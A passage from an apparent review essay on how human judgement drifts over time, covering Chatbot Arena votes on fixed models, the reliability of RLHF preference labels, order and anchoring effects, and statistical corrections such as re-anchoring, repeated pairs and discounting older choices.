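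Such an experiment would need about 720 participants, with about 180 in each of the four groups. That would give it an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the arms at the usual 5% level if the opening shifts the final gloss by 0.42 standard deviations with ratings, as the anchors did for commuting distance, and not at all with comparisons. Ou and colleagues had 30 people for each interface in each task.

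## Votes and preference labels on language models over time

Over more than a year, the public website Chatbot Arena has recorded far more comparisons than any laboratory study. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two language models side by side, and then votes for one of the answers, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

The first two buttons record an ordinary comparison. The fourth records that neither answer is good enough, which a choice between two options cannot show. The same votes can therefore show changes in people's standards as well as in their preferences between two models. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, used these votes to test whether people judge unchanged models more harshly over time.

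### An acceptance threshold that votes can reveal

In their model of a vote, the voter perceives the two answers as having qualities *q*<sub>a</sub> and *q*<sub>b</sub>, and has an acceptance threshold *r*. The voter presses "both are bad" when even the better answer falls below the threshold:

$$\max(q_a, q_b) < r$$

A voter rejects both answers if both fall below the voter's threshold, and otherwise prefers the better one. If the answers are worth 6 and 5, a voter with a threshold of 5.5 picks the first. If the threshold rises to 6.5, the same voter rejects both, although the first answer is still better by one point.

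More people will press "both are bad" if their thresholds rise, if they read more closely and notice more faults, or if the answers get worse for some outside reason, such as harder prompts. Chen and colleagues count both a higher threshold and closer reading as becoming pickier, because votes don't show which one occurred. But a higher threshold doesn't change which of two answers a person prefers, while closer reading might, by revealing an error in only one of them.

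To hold the models constant, Chen and colleagues kept only votes on pairs in which both models had a fixed version. These were either dated snapshots that a company publishes as unchanging, such as gpt-4-0613, or models with fixed, published weights. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs, from May 2023 to August 2024. They then fitted this regression:

$$\text{BothBad}_{ipt} = \alpha_p + \beta\,\text{Months}_t + \mathbf{x}_i'\gamma + \varepsilon_{ipt}$$

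BothBad is 1 if vote *i* on pair *p* at time *t* is "both are bad", and 0 otherwise. The fixed effect α<sub>p</sub> gives each pair its own baseline, so a pair that people often reject cannot create a trend just by appearing more often in some months. The coefficient β is the monthly change in the rate of "both are bad" votes on the same pair. The term **x**<sub>i</sub> contains optional details of the prompt, such as its language, and ε is random error.

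The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes both in May–October 2023 and in February–August 2024. The share rose in all of them, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. But the median pair, weighted by votes, was on the site for only 2.1 months, so the long trend comes from many short, overlapping records. Among pairs judged over at least six months, the share rose by 1.10 points a month.

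Meanwhile the models on the site improved greatly. On average, a model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet people rejected both answers in 19.4% of all votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, because they judged more harshly and this roughly offset the improvement in the answers.

In preference-based optimisation, a rising threshold would mainly affect when people stop. Participants in the study by Ou and colleagues could stop as soon as they were satisfied. An artist whose threshold rises with every good surface might use all twenty rounds and still be disappointed with a surface that would have satisfied them in round three.

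### Stricter people or harder questions

The public log contains no text, so it offers no direct way to check whether people began to ask harder questions. It labels each prompt by language, by whether it involves code or mathematics, and by seven marks of difficulty that a language model assigned. With controls for these labels, the trend is 1.63 points a month. Among easy English prompts without follow-up questions, it is 1.30, about three quarters of the original figure. But together the labels explain very little of the variation in votes, so prompts may have become harder in ways the labels don't capture.

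Changes in the website or in how companies ran the models do not seem to explain the rise either. The trend within periods when the voting page did not change is between 1.03 and 2.61 points a month, depending on how finely the analysis divides the time. For pairs of models whose answers stayed stable in length, the trend is 1.16 points a month. Traffic surged in the last week of the log and rejections jumped by almost 9 points, but without that week the trend is still 1.56 points a month.

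Chen and colleagues also examined whether individual voters became harsher or whether harsher people joined. They could follow voters only by a scrambled identifier derived from their network address. Among 24,508 identifiers whose votes spanned at least a month, rejections of the same pairs rose by 1.90 points a month. Among votes from the same identifier on the same pair, cast more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points a month, though with a standard error of 0.68.

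Several people can use the same network address, because a family or a university department can share one and an internet provider can give an old address to a new customer. Shared networks are also more likely than a single visitor to appear over several months, so the long-lived identifiers probably include many of them. Leaving out the most active 1% of identifiers hardly changed the result (1.83), which suggests that a few large networks did not cause it, but smaller shared networks could still have affected it.

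Newcomers also became harsher over time. Chen and colleagues took only the first recorded vote from each identifier and found that rejections of the same pair rose by 1.25 points per month. Practice on the site is unlikely to explain this, because these voters had no earlier votes on record, but they may have used better chatbots elsewhere.

Harder questions could also explain each of these patterns, since both returning visitors and late arrivals may have learned how to test a chatbot. Rising standards are the most likely explanation, but Chen and colleagues reach that conclusion by ruling out the alternatives they could measure.

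### Whether the comparisons held steady

Chen and colleagues measured preferences between the answers by counting how often the stronger model won in "decisive" votes, where people picked one answer. They defined the stronger model by a Bradley–Terry rating fitted once to the whole period, and left out pairs with nearly equal ratings. The table gives the change in percentage points per month, with standard errors in brackets.

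| Outcome on the same pair of models | May 2023 to August 2024 | January to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are bad | +1.71 (0.18) | +1.91 (0.23) |
| One answer wins | −1.62 (0.14) | −1.96 (0.16) |
| Tie | −0.09 (0.22) | +0.05 (0.29) |
| Stronger model wins, among decisive votes | +0.13 (0.13) | 0.00 (0.13) |

In 2024, rejections rose by about 14 points in total, while the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend (95% interval for the total change: −1.9 to 1.9 points). We would expect this if the level of people's scale had shifted but their preferences had not, and Chen and colleagues conclude that relative comparisons held steady.

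That conclusion does not cover 2023. In the first months of the data, the stronger model's share fell as much as 9.4 points below its May 2023 level. It then partly recovered, and from December onwards it stayed between 4.1 and 6.0 points below that level. The straight line in the table does not show this fall and partial recovery because 92% of the votes date from 2024.

A lasting fall of 5 points in the share, from 72% to 67% for example, would shrink the difference in utility under the Bradley–Terry model by a quarter. Voters may have become less careful or less able to tell the answers apart, or some of the early models may have changed while keeping the same name. The early votes are few and involve a small set of models. Among these, the answers of chatglm-6b became about 23% shorter per month, and those of RWKV-4-Raven-14B became about 18% longer.

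Even the flat line for 2024 may be misleading, because it counts only votes that chose an answer. By August, about 14 of every 100 votes had moved from a choice to "both are bad", and nobody knows which answer those voters would have picked. Suppose 70 of 100 votes are decisive at first, and 47 of them (67%) go to the stronger model. If the 14 votes that later move to "both are bad" would have split evenly, the stronger model's share rises to 71% (40 of the remaining 56) without any change in preferences. A share that stayed at 67% would therefore hide a fall of about 4 points in how often people prefer the stronger model.

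The threshold alone should not cause an error that large. One way to derive the Bradley–Terry model is to assume that the perceived quality of each model's answers follows a skewed curve called the Gumbel distribution. With this curve, the quality of the better answer does not depend on which model wrote it, so raising the threshold does not change the stronger model's share. With Thurstone's bell curves, raising the threshold until rejections go from 10% to 24% increases the share only from 67% to about 68%.

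Both calculations ignore ties and treat all prompts alike. But people probably reject both answers most often on hard prompts, where the stronger model may have an unusually large or small advantage. Losing those votes could shift the stronger model's share in either direction. Chen and colleagues recommend a forced choice with a separate question about whether each answer is acceptable, which would avoid the problem.

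A stable average can also hide changes in individual preferences. If one voter goes from picking the stronger model 67% of the time to 80%, and another goes from 67% to 54%, the average stays the same. Voters could also change their taste together, such as from long answers to short ones, without changing the average, as long as the stronger model writes the longer answer in about half of the pairs. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the pooled share can hide opposite changes in different pairs. Although the models in a pair stay the same, each vote concerns a new prompt and new answers, so the data do not show whether anyone would make the same choice again.

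The study is therefore good evidence that pairwise comparison avoided a large shared drift in standards during 2024, but much weaker evidence that people's preferences stayed the same.

### The influence of the previous vote

The trend over months cannot show anchoring within a session, but Chen and colleagues also tested whether the strength of one pair of models affects the voter's next verdict. The site selects the models for each vote, so the strength of the previous pair is close to random. A relationship between that strength and the next verdict is therefore probably an effect of what the voter had just read.

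People were 0.11 percentage points less likely to reject both answers for every 100 points higher the better model in their previous vote was rated, with a standard error of 0.09. A lead of 100 rating points corresponds to an expected score of 64%. When each identifier was its own baseline, the effect was 0.25 percentage points, with the same standard error. Reading a strong answer made people very slightly more lenient, if it had any effect, whereas the laboratory experiments on faces found contrast with the previous item.

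Such a small effect also limits how people could have formed their standards. Over the whole period, rejections of the same pair rose by about 7.3 points for each 100 points of improvement in the average model on the site. If this happened entirely because people judged answers against the average of the last *n* pairs they had seen, one pair would raise the chance of rejecting the next by 7.3/*n* points. The first estimate rules out an increase above about 0.07 points, so *n* would have to be more than 100. The average identifier in the log cast fewer than four votes, so people would have had to form most of this standard somewhere else.

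This test covers only "both are bad" votes, so it doesn't show whether a strong previous pair affects which of the next two answers a person prefers. Researchers could check this in the same log by comparing the stronger model's share of decisive votes after strong pairs and after weak ones.

They could also test the claim by Brochu and colleagues that early experiences dominate later judgements. Since the site selected each visitor's first pair, some visitors happened to start with excellent models and others with poor ones. If first impressions last, the two groups' judgements should still differ ten votes later. The analysis should compare people who started in the same week, because the mix of models changed over time. It would also have to account for dropout, since visitors who start with poor models may leave sooner.

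### Re-anchoring with unchanged models

Chen and colleagues found that rejections rose significantly for 17 of the 18 fixed models on Arena that had at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. A company that tracked rejections of one such model would usually have concluded that the model was getting worse, even though it had not changed. Chen and colleagues then tried to remove the rise by *re-anchoring*, which means correcting a verdict using reference items that have not changed.

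For each model, they used only pairs without that model to estimate how rejections had changed from month to month. They then subtracted these changes from the verdicts on the model's own pairs. Suppose people rejected both answers in 10% of votes on one model's pairs in January and 18% in June, while rejections on all other pairs rose by 7 points. Re-anchoring leaves a rise of 1 point. Across the 18 models, the average trend fell from +1.40 to +0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall.

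This is a strong result for anyone who has to use absolute verdicts, because the correction came from votes on other models' pairs. But it does not show that the voters had changed, since the method removes any change that affects all pairs alike, including a shift to harder questions. A stricter check would be to have people judge the same prompts and answers in every period.

Removing the drift is not always the right aim. If people really need better answers than they did a year ago, their harsher ratings are accurate for a company deciding whether its product is good enough today. Chen and colleagues suggest publishing figures with and without the drift removed. They also warn developers that a label such as "acceptable" did not mean the same thing in 2023 as in 2024, which matters for RLHF if a training set combines labels from both years.

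### When preference labels are ratings

Datasets for RLHF rarely allow such checks, because the same person seldom judges the same answer twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should check whether the labels reflect preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They borrow the term *non-attitude* from research on opinion polls, where people often answer questions they have no view on. They write that other labels may come from preferences people construct on the spot or from misunderstandings of the task.

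In data from *PluriHarms* (2026), leaving out inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The raters used a 100-point scale to judge how harmful it would be to answer each prompt accurately and helpfully. The figure comes from ratings rather than comparisons, and the dataset contains no answers from language models.

Ghafouri and colleagues measured consistency by grouping the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculating how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation expected if they had grouped that person's ratings at random. Someone who gives every prompt about self-harm a 90 and every prompt about privacy a 40 counts as very consistent, while someone who separates mild from dangerous requests within each theme counts as less consistent, although each rating may be stable. An "inconsistent"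 result therefore does not necessarily mean that a person changed their mind about a prompt.

The appendix describes how they simulated the reversals, by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and taking the majority verdict. Compared with drawing from all raters, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The published percentage may combine the two, since their total of 28 is 18.6% of about 150 prompts.

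Random groups of five would also disagree about borderline prompts, so some of these reversals could have occurred even if the halves did not differ. The halves did differ, however, with the more consistent raters giving harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. The choice of raters therefore matters, but this does not show that the consistent raters were right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

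They have better evidence of instability from PRISM, in which people rated chatbots' answers. They found 44 cases in which someone had rated the same answer from the same model more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. They attribute 25 of these cases to non-attitudes, based on their own reading of the content. But they selected the cases because the scores differed, so the cases show that large changes happen but can't be used to estimate how often.

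These ratings also cannot show whether comparisons would be equally unstable. The person who rated the greeting 10 and later 100 may have used the scale differently the second time, and a comparison could remove that effect. Or they may have had no opinion of the greeting, in which case their choice between two greetings would also be arbitrary.

### Asking for the same comparison again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest of pairwise comparisons. Participants read two chatbot answers to a question they had asked earlier, only one of which drew on stored information about them. They said which answer was much or slightly better, or that the two were about the same. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%.

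People whose preferences never changed could produce this result. Someone who picks the better of two answers 80% of the time will make the same choice twice in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. Some of the changes may also have been to "about the same" rather than to the other answer. To distinguish drift from random error, researchers would have to repeat the comparisons after different intervals. Random error should produce about the same agreement after an hour as after a month, provided people do not remember their answers, while drift should lower agreement over time.

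Participants repeated 74% of the choices in which they had called one answer much better, and 59% of those in which they had called it slightly better. We expect close choices to be less reliable, but with so few pairs this difference could be due to chance.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people notice when someone changes their choice. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot answers and then explained their decisions. In a fifth of the trials, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. They failed to notice the swap in 91% of 200 such trials. This suggests that people do not hold firmly to a choice between two unfamiliar texts. It does not mean that 91% of ordinary labels are unreliable, because nobody swaps the answers in ordinary annotation and the dataset keeps the original choice.

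The participants agreed with the labels already in the dataset only 56% of the time, little more than chance. Those labels came from other people, so the disagreement combines differences in taste with random error, and we cannot tell from it whether anyone's preference changed.

Wu's experiments with reward models show how easily a developer could miss unreliable labels. When Wu reversed 10% of the labels at random before training, the smaller of two reward models lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the average gap between that model's scores for the preferred and rejected answers, while halving the larger model's gap took about 33%. Reversing the closest 30% of comparisons did far more damage than reversing the clearest 30%. Close comparisons are also the ones in which a slight drift in preference is most likely to change the answer.

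Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that developers repeat 5 to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 labels would add $250 to a budget of $5,000. If developers recorded when each repeat took place, they could also use the repeats to look for drift.

### A shift that many raters share

Averaging many people's answers does not help if their working conditions bias them all in the same direction. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that the strain of labelling distressing conversations for hours may lead raters to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and validation over those that move on to practical help.

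A comparison would not cancel this bias, because it affects only one of the two answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe the result with a simple formula. Let *p*<sub>0</sub> be the usual chance that people prefer the comforting answer, δ the amount by which strain raises it, and *f* the share of labels from people under strain. The chance in the combined data is then

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\,\delta$$

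In one of their examples, strain affects 20% of the labels and raises the chance of choosing the comforting answer by 15 percentage points in those labels. A pair that would have split 50 to 50 splits 53 to 47, however many labels the developer collects. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model that fits these labels exactly gives the comforting answer an extra 0.12 units of reward.

Training can magnify this small advantage. Developers usually penalise the language model for moving away from its starting point. If the penalty has strength λ, then in the ideal case training multiplies the odds of the comforting answer relative to the other by *e*<sup>0.12/λ</sup>. This factor is 1.13 when λ is 1 and 3.3 when λ is 0.1.

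All these numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk did not measure any raters, and they point out that most public evidence of strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, not from people who compare chatbots' answers. The most direct of their five predictions is that a rater's preference for unconditional validation should grow with the amount of distressing material that person has seen. Testing this requires each rater's history of tasks and choices, which companies do not publish.

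They also propose a pilot study that anyone could run. It would collect five answers to each of 200 prompts from three versions of one public language model, taken from successive stages of training, and measure how quickly and strongly the answers offer comfort. The pilot would show whether these measures are reliable and whether the versions differ. It could not show that tired or distressed raters caused a difference, because the versions also differ in training data and methods, and because another language model, GPT-4o, produced the preference labels for new answers in this model's training.

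## Statistical corrections and study designs that reduce the bias

Researchers can design a study so that a bias cancels out or becomes visible, or they can correct the answers afterwards with a statistical model. Each remedy works only for certain biases. For example, swapping the left and right items in a pair deals with a judge's preference for the left side, but not with a change in the judge's taste.

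### Balancing sides and order

Showing each option equally often on both sides removes nearly all of the bias from a constant preference for one side. *PriorProof* (2026) did something close to this when it had people and language models compare formal mathematical proofs. The raters saw 100 presentations of 76 different pairs, with 12 pairs shown three times each. For 10 of these 12, the order of the two proofs changed between showings. *PriorProof* kept each rater's majority answer for each repeated pair.

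If someone picks the better proof 80% of the time, the majority of three judgements will be right about 90% of the time, so repetition reduces random error. But with three showings, a proof can't appear equally often on each side, so a rater who always picks the left will favour whichever proof appeared there more often. Only two pairs were shown in the same order every time, which is too few to tell a side preference from random error.

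Randomising the order of the items corrects for order effects only on average. Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, cite a study of figure skating in which performing one place later raised a skater's final percentile by 2% on average. A random draw gives every skater the same chance of a late place, but it does not help whoever goes first. Nor does it remove the effect for the artist, who goes through one session in one order. In RLHF, each of many workers can see the items in a different random order, so much of the effect cancels when developers pool the labels.

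*Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) applies this principle to language models that rate items in batches. In its model, a rating can depend on the earlier ratings in the batch, on whether the item comes first, and on the batch as a whole, but these influences do not depend on which item is being rated. If the allocation treats all items alike, the influences favour no item on average.

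An optimiser cannot fully randomise its pairs, because it chooses each one using earlier answers, but it can avoid always showing the previous winner. *Anchor-Based Heteroscedastic Noise for Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Sinaga, Martinelli and Kaski, 2024) describes pairing a challenger with the previous winner as a common strategy, and contrasts it with rules that choose both options together, for example by the expected utility of the better one. Such rules can leave out the previous winner, so any advantage it gains from having been chosen before has fewer chances to bias the answers. Sinaga and colleagues test how well their rules search, but not whether people favour the previous winner.

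### Repeating pairs to separate noise from drift

Suppose a program asks an artist to choose between pairs, and repeats some pairs after a few minutes and others at the end of a long session. The artist makes the same choice in 85% of the quick repeats and 70% of the late ones. If taste hardly changes within minutes, the quick repeats measure random error, and the further 15-point drop comes from something that changed during the session.

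The artist's preference must have reversed in more than 15% of the pairs, because random error hides some of the reversals. Let *p* be the chance that the artist picks the surface they currently prefer. Two choices agree if both are correct or both are slips:

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.85$$

This gives a *p* of about 0.92. If the preference has reversed by the second showing, the two choices agree only when exactly one of them is a slip, which happens 15% of the time. If *c* is the share of pairs with a reversed preference, then

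$$0.85\,(1-c) + 0.15\,c = 0.70$$

and *c* is about 0.21, so the artist now prefers the other surface in about a fifth of the pairs.

The 21% estimate is probably too low, because the calculation treats all pairs as equally clear, although drift should reverse close pairs first. Suppose that half of the pairs are so clear that the artist always repeats the choice, and that quick repeats of the other half agree 70% of the time, which still gives an average of 85%. If only the close pairs reverse, each reversal lowers a pair's expected agreement by 40 points (from 70% to 30%) instead of 70 points, so 37.5% of all pairs must have reversed to produce the same drop.

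Tiredness could also lower agreement without any change in taste. To check this, the program should show some pairs twice in quick succession near the end of the session. If answers to those repeats agree only about 61% of the time, extra noise in the late answers is enough to explain the drop to 70%. If they still agree 85% of the time, drift is the better explanation. The direction of the changes also helps, because slips go both ways, whereas a growing taste for dull surfaces should mostly switch choices from the glossier surface to the duller one.

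An artist who sees the same pair again too soon may remember the first answer and repeat it, which makes the noise look smaller than it is and the drift larger. Showing other pairs in between reduces this problem.

A study would need about 120 repeats of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 85% and 70%. That is far more than an artist willing to make only twenty clicks could provide. A developer who repeated 5% of 10,000 labels, as in the example by Ghafouri and colleagues, would have 500 repeats.

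### Removing the influence of earlier ratings

When assimilation and contrast follow regular rules, a program can try to reverse their effects. Suppose Hitczenko's model of survey answers holds for the artist, with a weight of 0.9 on the true opinion and 0.1 on the previous answer. If the artist gives an 8 followed by a 5, the corrected second rating is (5 − 0.1 × 8) / 0.9, or about 4.7. If there was no assimilation, the correction introduces an error of about 0.3 points. The correction also increases random error, by about 12% if the errors in the two recorded ratings are independent and equally large.

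Mozer, Pashler and colleagues (2010) developed a more flexible version in *Improving Human Judgments by Decontaminating Sequential Dependencies*. They treat a person's internal impressions as hidden values and infer them from the whole series of ratings with a conditional random field, a statistical model that estimates all the hidden values in a sequence together and lets neighbouring ones influence each other. They limit the patterns the model can learn using theories of relative judgement, in which people rate an item against reference points from recent experience.

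The method reduced the error of people's judgements by more than 20% in two experiments on estimating lengths. The experimenters knew the correct lengths, so they could check the corrections. Nobody can check a correction to the artist's ratings in this way, and a rule learned from lengths may not apply to gloss and colour. The method also removes only the influence of recent items, so it does not correct a lasting change in the rater's standard.

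### Ratings that improve as the judge sees more

Wang and Pananjady address a different problem, which is that the first items in a series have little to be compared with. In their model, the judge scores each item by its rank among the items so far:

$$y_t = \frac{r_t}{t+1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here *y*<sub>t</sub> is the score of the *t*-th item, *r*<sub>t</sub> is its rank among the first *t* items, with 1 for the worst, and ε<sub>t</sub> is random error. Without random error, the first item always gets ½. Wang and Pananjady prove that if a judge considers every order equally likely, these scores are the best guesses of the items' final standing in terms of squared error. Even a careful judge would therefore give biased early scores.

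The table applies the model to five items, without random error.

| Position | True rank (1 is worst) | Rank among the items so far | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 of 1 | 0.50 |
| Second | 3 | 2 of 2 | 0.67 |
| Third | 4 | 3 of 3 | 0.75 |
| Fourth | 5 | 4 of 4 | 0.80 |
| Fifth | 2 | 2 of 5 | 0.33 |

The scores put the fifth item last, although the first is worse. The correction converts each score back to a rank and inserts the item at that rank in the list. For the fifth item, 0.33 × 6 is 2, so it goes second from the bottom, just above the first item. Without random error, this always recovers the correct order.

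To test the model, Wang and Pananjady showed people online circles of different sizes and asked where each circle ranked by size in the whole set. Fifty people saw circles in the order in the table, and only 10 rated the fifth circle higher than the first.

Afterwards the same people said from memory which of the two circles was larger, and 25 of 50 were right. Sixteen people got only this comparison right and one got only the ratings right, so comparing was more accurate than rating here. But half were still wrong, perhaps because the fifth circle followed three large ones and people remembered it as small. Another 50 people saw the circles with the smallest and second-smallest swapped, so the effect of the large circles favoured the correct answer. In this group, 47 got the comparison right and 49 got the ratings right.

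Another experiment doesn't establish that early items change a person's scale, because its instructions alone could explain the whole difference between its two groups. People were told to rate each circle's place within its own set on a ten-point scale. One group of 25 people saw five small circles and then five large ones, and a second group saw the same five large circles twice. The first group gave the last five circles an average of 8.99, and the second gave them 6.78. Wang and Pananjady take this difference as evidence that ratings are relative, but perfectly accurate answers would have averaged 8 in the first group and 5.5 in the second.

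The better evidence for a shift comes from within the second group. This group gave the five large circles an average of 7.94 the first time and 6.78 the second, although the circles' correct places within the set were the same both times.

### What the correction gained

Wang and Pananjady applied their correction to all three experiments. To allow for judges who start with some idea of what to expect, they added imaginary earlier items, the number of which is called the prior size. An experienced judge has a large prior size, so the correction changes the scores less.

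| Experiment | Result of the correction |
|---|---|
| 240 people, every order of five circles | Worse than the raw scores, because it corrected too much |
| 50 people, five small or large circles followed by five large ones | Better than the raw scores with a prior size of 5 or 10, but not with 0 |
| 100 people, the two orders with the smallest circles first and last | Better than the raw scores with several prior sizes |

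The correction helped when the order was unusual and hurt when people saw every order equally often. Wang and Pananjady also compared several prior sizes on the same data they used to measure the gain, whereas a real user would have to choose one in advance. They suggest choosing the size by using experiments where the correct order is known, or by maximising the agreement between the corrected rankings of two judges who saw the same series.

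They recommend the method only as an additional aid. An employer might look again at a candidate whose corrected rank differs from the raw score, but should not replace the raw scores with the corrected ranks.

### Raters who become stricter

A rater's standard can also change over a long series. Wang and Pananjady mention the GRE, an admissions test for graduate study, where organisers can insert essays with known scores and tell graders when their scores deviate. This check would not work for the artist's surfaces, which have no correct scores.

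The *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) corrects such changes statistically. Rasch models separate the quality of the work from the severity of the rater. In the usual version, a rater's severity and consistency are constant, so the order of marking makes no difference. The dynamic version lets both change along the series, much like the level *a*(*t*) and the stretch *b*(*t*) of the artist's scale.

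Such a model needs something to compare each rater with. If two teachers mark the same essays in different orders, an essay that one marks early and the other marks late helps to show which of them has become stricter. One artist who rates each surface once provides no such overlap.

### Giving less weight to old choices

Pairwise comparison cancels shifts in a person's overall rating level, but not changes in taste. The usual statistical models of dependent choices are little help with changes in taste. As Cattelan explains, the answers are independent if a different person makes each comparison, but only a study that pools many people's preferences can use that design. For a single artist, the simplest remedy is to give recent choices more weight than old ones.

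The program does this by multiplying each choice's contribution to the log-likelihood by a weight that shrinks with age:

$$\ell(u) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \gamma^{\,n-i}\,\log P(w_i \text{ over } l_i)$$

Here *w*<sub>i</sub> and *l*<sub>i</sub> are the winner and loser of the *i*-th of *n* comparisons, and γ is the factor that multiplies a choice's weight at each later step. If γ is 0.95, the latest choice has weight 1, the one before it has weight 0.95, and a choice 20 steps old has weight 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.36.

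Suppose the artist chose A over B ten times, changed taste, and then chose B over A ten times. Equal weights give B half of the total weight. With a γ of 0.95, B gets 63%, and with 0.90 it gets 74%. The artist now chooses B every time, so even the stronger discount leaves the program's estimate well short of the current preference.

If the artist's taste has not changed, the discount wastes data. The table gives the number of equally weighted choices that would estimate a fixed preference with the same precision as the discounted data, assuming every choice is equally informative.

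| Weight per step | Weight of a choice 20 steps old | Precision of 20 choices | Precision of 155 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 20 | 155 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 19.9 | 130 |
| 0.95 | 0.36 | 18.4 | 39 |
| 0.90 | 0.12 | 14.9 | 19 |

A weight of 0.95 discards little of the information in the artist's twenty clicks. For someone who makes 155 choices, like the students in Peterson and Brown's experiment, it discards about three quarters of the information and doubles the standard error. A longer session doesn't raise the precision above that of 39 choices.

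Giving older choices less weight has another drawback in an optimiser, which often rules out a whole region of settings early on and stops testing it. With a weight of 0.95 per step, each of those early choices counts for only 0.05 after sixty steps. The optimiser's estimates for the region become uncertain again, and it may spend new rounds there. This is useful if the artist now likes those settings, but otherwise it wastes the artist's time.

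Discounting older answers also assumes that the newest ones are the most accurate. This is reasonable if the artist's taste has changed. But if the artist is tired, or likes the incumbent more only because they just chose it, the discount gives the most weight to the most biased answers. Nor does it reduce contraction or contrast, which come from the items seen just before each choice and so affect recent choices as much as old ones.

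### From tennis to language models

Statisticians first used changing utilities mainly for sport. *A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2023) traces the time-varying model to work on sports results by Fahrmeir and Tutz in 1994, and notes its use in Glicko, a rating system that updates players' strengths after new results. Cattelan describes a 2011 model by McHale and Morton that gives less weight to old tennis matches because its purpose is to predict future ones. Giving less weight to the artist's earlier choices makes sense for the same reason if the goal is a surface the artist will like tomorrow, but not if the goal is to describe the artist's average taste over the session.

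One tennis player can improve while the others stay the same, but when the artist tires of gloss, every glossy surface becomes less appealing at once. A program could represent this by adding time as an input to its Gaussian process, so that similar settings have similar utilities at nearby times. A few late choices against glossy surfaces would then lower the estimated utility of all of them. This requires an assumption about how fast taste changes, just as discounting requires a value of γ.

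*Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) applies discounting to direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. Its version lets the reward of an answer depend on when people judged it, and gives more weight to recent labels. As the discount factor γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary direct preference optimisation. The paper proves bounds on the estimation error, which depend on how much drift the analysis allows.

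Its experiments simulated the drift by changing the labels in existing datasets. They show that discounting older data helps when preferences change in the simulated way, but they do not show that real preferences change enough to justify the lost data. In the 2024 Chatbot Arena votes, people's standards rose steadily while the stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed flat. Discounting old votes because standards had risen would have discarded information about preferences that had apparently stayed the same.

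Research on *duelling bandits* deals with a similar problem. An algorithm repeatedly picks two options, observes which one wins, and uses the result to pick the next two. In the non-stationary version, the chances of winning can change, so the algorithm has to keep testing options that lost earlier, which requires extra comparisons. According to Goldberger and Rudi, even ordinary duelling-bandit methods for finding the best few options tend to need far more answers than a small study can collect. These methods are better suited to a website with thousands of visitors than to one artist.

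### Combining ratings with comparisons

Two works from 2026 combine ratings and comparisons to save effort. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) treats a rating as a comparison with a threshold, as Goldberger and Rudi do, and estimates the threshold along with the items' utilities. In tests on synthetic data, mixing the two formats gave more accurate scores for the same budget than using either alone, when the order of the top items mattered most and the program directed comparisons to those items.

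Goldberger and Rudi first collect thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings to show roughly which items are good, then use comparisons to put the good ones in order. They found that a program choosing the questions can easily request too many ratings, because each rating also reduces uncertainty about the average utility of all the items, which does not help find the best ones. Their method ignores that information when it chooses the next question. In simulations, it outperformed the few existing methods.

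Neither work models drift. Fageot and colleagues use one threshold for all ratings and treat the answers as independent given the utilities and the threshold. Suppose two surfaces are equally good, each with a utility 1 above the artist's threshold at the start. The first has a 73% chance of a thumbs-up. By the time the artist rates the second, the threshold has risen by 1, so the second has a 50% chance. From such ratings, a model with a fixed threshold will estimate the second surface's utility as 1 lower than the first's.

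Goldberger and Rudi's model gives each item one fixed utility and passes information from one comparison to another. If A has beaten B and C has beaten D, a later win for B over C also raises the estimate for A and lowers the one for D. This makes good use of a small number of comparisons if taste is stable. But if the artist's opinion of A has changed since the first comparison, the outdated answer also affects the estimates for the other items.

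Yet combining ratings with comparisons is a good way to detect drift. If comparisons show that early and late surfaces are equally good while the share of thumbs-up falls from 73% to 50%, the artist's threshold for a thumbs-up has probably risen. To detect drift this way, Fageot and colleagues' model would need a threshold that can change over time, and the program would have to include comparisons between surfaces rated early and surfaces rated late. It would also have to keep numerical ratings from influencing the comparisons, as happened with numerical estimates in the experiments by Bahník and colleagues.

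### Examples called anchors

The title of the paper by Sinaga and colleagues could suggest a correction for anchoring bias, but their "anchors" are examples that the user supplies before the search. The user picks options that they expect to judge reliably, as a chemist might pick familiar molecules. The program then assumes less noise for options close to these examples:

$$\sigma^2(x) = a\,e^{-q(x)}$$

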